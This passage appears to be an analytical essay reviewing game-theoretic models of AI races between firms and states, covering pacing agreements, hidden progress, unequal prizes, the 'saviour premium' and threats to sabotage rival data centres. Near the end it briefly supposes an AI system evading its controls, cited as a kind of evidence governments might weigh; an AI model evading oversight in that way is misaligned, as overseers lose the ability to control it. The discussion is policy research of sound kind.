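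The middle range resembles a trust dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival races throughout, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. If it races at once, it earns 0.3448. This small difference is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would earn more by pacing.

A very high hazard can make a leader slow down even if its rival never will, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. A leader that returns to the safety threshold makes everyone safe until its rival catches up, whereas a follower that slows down removes no danger because the leader is still as capable as before. Evidence of shared danger should therefore affect a leading state more than one that is behind.

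Faster progress in safety research also favours restraint. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, firms give up much less growth by pacing, and the hazard needed to rule out permanent racing falls from 1 to 0.2. In this model, the smaller loss of growth outweighs any incentive to race that better safety research might create by making each step less dangerous. Firms that care more about the future are also more willing to pace.

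But pacing may fail if firms have already gone far beyond the safety threshold. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and a leader facing a long wait for safety research to catch up may prefer to keep racing and enjoy its profits while they last. The model therefore gives a reason to act early, since evidence that would have led firms to pace at the threshold may not stop them once they are far beyond it.

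### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may not know how advanced a company is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between when a firm develops a model and when it releases it. The rival can't observe the model until its release, so a firm that secretly speeds up during the delay gains a lead of L·(1 − g) before its rival can react.

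No pacing agreement holds if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, whatever the delay. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is high enough, but at hazards in between it survives only if the delay is short. With g = 0.5 and the other values from the paper's illustrations, the formula allows a delay of about 0.09 when the hazard is a constant 0.6, and about 0.6 when it is 0.9. A delay of 1 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the race is more dangerous because a cheat's profits are less likely to last.

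In this version, both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, because a firm that starts even with a racing rival cannot lower the danger by slowing down. High risk makes a pacing agreement easier to keep but does not ensure that the firms will make one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators monitor their internal work. Their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

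Both models describe firms, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* says only that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A state would care about the lives lost in a disaster as well as the lost income, which should make it more cautious than a firm. But in the models, firms' profits change smoothly with their capabilities, whereas a state may believe that finishing slightly ahead would let it dominate its rival for good. States are also less likely than firms to let a rival's inspectors into their laboratories.

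### A prize that only the winner gets

A disaster can harm every state even when the winner of a race can keep the benefits to itself. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the value of a safe victory at 1 and the loser's share at 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. They assume that a state that races instead of pausing runs a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states, and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause.

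In their model, each state has two thresholds for how bad it considers a catastrophe. Above one, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the other, it pauses even if its rival races. If both states are above both thresholds, they pause, and if both are below them, they race. If each would pause only if the other did, they are in a trust dilemma, which can arise partly because the model lets a catastrophe be worse than losing to a rival. The leader may also pause while the weaker state races, because the weaker state sees a chance to overtake.

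The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level. A smaller prize lowers the thresholds, so states could hold back at a lower estimate of the danger. Evidence that a country could share in the benefits of a rival's AI, or that winning would not bring military dominance, could therefore end a race without changing anyone's view of the danger. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible could also end a race, because the states would be less sure of gaining anything from it.

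Roussel and his co-authors conclude that a halt may become possible as concern about AI grows. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. The mathematics does not depend on where they work, but the claim that governments are moving towards the thresholds needs better evidence. It rests partly on open letters and opinion polls, which are better evidence of what researchers and the public fear than of how governments rank the outcomes.

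Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He considers the last stage of a race to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at every mental task. A state can deploy its system first or let its rival do so. Both states suffer if the deployed system proves unsafe, so the harm from a disaster is the same whichever state goes first and doesn't affect which option a state prefers.

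In this example, the winner gets a prize of 50, deploying costs 10, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster, so the 10 percent risk is an expected loss of 100 for each.

| Cost of a disaster to each state | Result of going first | Result of going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −65 | −100 | 35 |
| 2,000 | −165 | −200 | 35 |

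A state expects to lose 65 by going first and 100 by going second, so it deploys. Doubling the harm from the disaster increases both losses by the same amount, so the state still has as much reason to deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy despite expecting a loss. A worse disaster enlarges this region because states expect to lose by deploying over a wider range of prizes, but are no less inclined to deploy.

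He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. The self-deterrence that Sagan hoped for also depended on the attacker being able to avoid nuclear winter by not attacking. In Tan's race, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system.

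Tan's result follows from his assumptions, but it shows less about shared danger than it first appears to, because he compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. He acknowledges this when he discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Evidence about the size of a disaster can therefore influence both states while they still believe the race can be stopped, and lose that influence once each assumes the other will finish it.

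Tan's own remedies would reduce the advantage of going first or increase the penalty for causing harm. In the example, neither state would want to go first if the second were guaranteed more than about 39 percent of the benefits. Tan also proposes making the state that deploys liable for the damage, in addition to the harm it suffers itself. That would restore a penalty that falls only on the reckless state, but no court could enforce it after human extinction, and few could make a great power pay even for a smaller disaster.

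He also argues that smaller accidents will not stop the race, because they leave the prize intact. That is true if each state is already certain that its rival will continue. But an accident could help if it changed that expectation, for example by leading both governments to suspend development while each could see that the other had stopped.

A shared danger is also more likely to restrain competitors when there are fewer of them and they can tolerate losing to each other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that may deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, if the rivals are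 only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Whose system is dangerous?

The states in the examples so far have agreed about the danger. In practice, a government may accept that AI could destroy everyone yet still believe that only its rival's system is likely to do so. American officials already speak of dangerous Chinese models in this way.

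Such a belief can turn fear of disaster into a reason to race. Suppose the prize in Tan's example is still 50, but each state thinks its own system has a 95 percent chance of being safe and its rival's an 85 percent chance. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, a state now expects to lose 12.5 by going first and 150 by going second, so its advantage from going first has risen from 35 to 137.5. If a disaster means a loss of 2,000, the advantage rises to 237.5.

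Tan calls the extra reason to go first the "saviour premium", which equals the harm from the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two estimated chances of safety. In the example, a state would deploy even if the prize were shared or worth nothing, because it thinks it is protecting the world from a worse system. Evidence that a disaster would harm everyone therefore intensifies the race in this case, because the more seriously each state takes the danger, the faster it wants to go.

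If each state believes its own system is safer, each has an added reason to race, but they cannot both be right. Tests that both accepted could remove that reason by showing that the systems were equally dangerous. A state that learned its rival's system was safer would have a reason to hold back. Evidence about particular systems is therefore more useful than another warning about AI in general. A government would still have to trust the tests, and it has an obvious reason to doubt any that favour its rival.

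Learning more about a rival does not always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed while developing a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less. But the risk can also rise, presumably because states that find they are close have more reason to take chances. The danger is usually greater when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

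This need not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see whether a rival has broken an agreement to slow down, while Emery-Xu and his co-authors consider states that learn how strong a rival is while competing to win. An inspection that could confirm a pause without revealing how advanced a state's AI was would provide the first kind of information and little of the second. It may be difficult to design, since both kinds depend on knowing what happens inside a laboratory.

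States may also disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose the damage to a state would be 20 times what it gains from its own project. A government that puts the probability at 10 percent expects damage of twice the gain, while one that puts it at 1 percent expects damage of a fifth of the gain. In Conitzer's game, the sceptical government goes ahead whatever the other does. If a second project adds no danger, the worried government then goes ahead too, because holding back would give up the gain without reducing the risk.

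The less worried state can therefore decide the outcome for both, so convincing only one government may achieve little. A government that hopes to win an AI race could also demand more proof than scientists can supply, as the CIA expected Soviet officials to do over nuclear winter. Officials would find it harder to dismiss a demonstration that their own state's AI system had evaded its controls than a survey of researchers, but they could still treat the evasion as a fault that engineers had fixed.

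### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If a shared danger does not stop the race, a state could threaten its rival with a separate harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state bidding for dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps through physical attacks on data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

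Sabotage harms only the state that races so, in terms of Conitzer's game, a state can now avoid all of the threatened harm by holding back, whatever its rival does. Suppose a project would cost a state 30 and bring it 100 if completed. Once the chance of sabotage exceeds 70 percent, the state expects to lose money by starting. To be deterred, it only has to believe that its rival can and will destroy the project. It doesn't have to care about the rest of the world or believe that AI could escape human control.

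The threat of sabotage could therefore deter even a government that dismisses every warning about a shared catastrophe. It could also support an agreement by making secret development less attractive. But a state can defend itself against sabotage in ways that would not work against a global disaster. It might bury its data centres, spread them across many sites or improve its cyber defences. If one state could do this much better than its rival, it could wreck the rival's project and continue with its own.

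Both sides would also have to recognise when a project had gone too far. A government that waits for clear evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence may act too late, while one that acts on weak evidence may attack an ordinary commercial data centre. Katzke and Futerman treat such attacks as one of the main dangers of a race, because a state might convince itself that a strike would stay limited. They note that the option of using conventional weapons or cyberattacks could make a strike more likely, since the attacker might expect milder retaliation.

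They also describe how better security could make an attack more likely, even if both governments understood that a war might ruin them. Rivals who can steal a project's research may keep pace with it and have less need to attack, but if security prevents theft, they may see sabotage as their only way to avoid falling behind.
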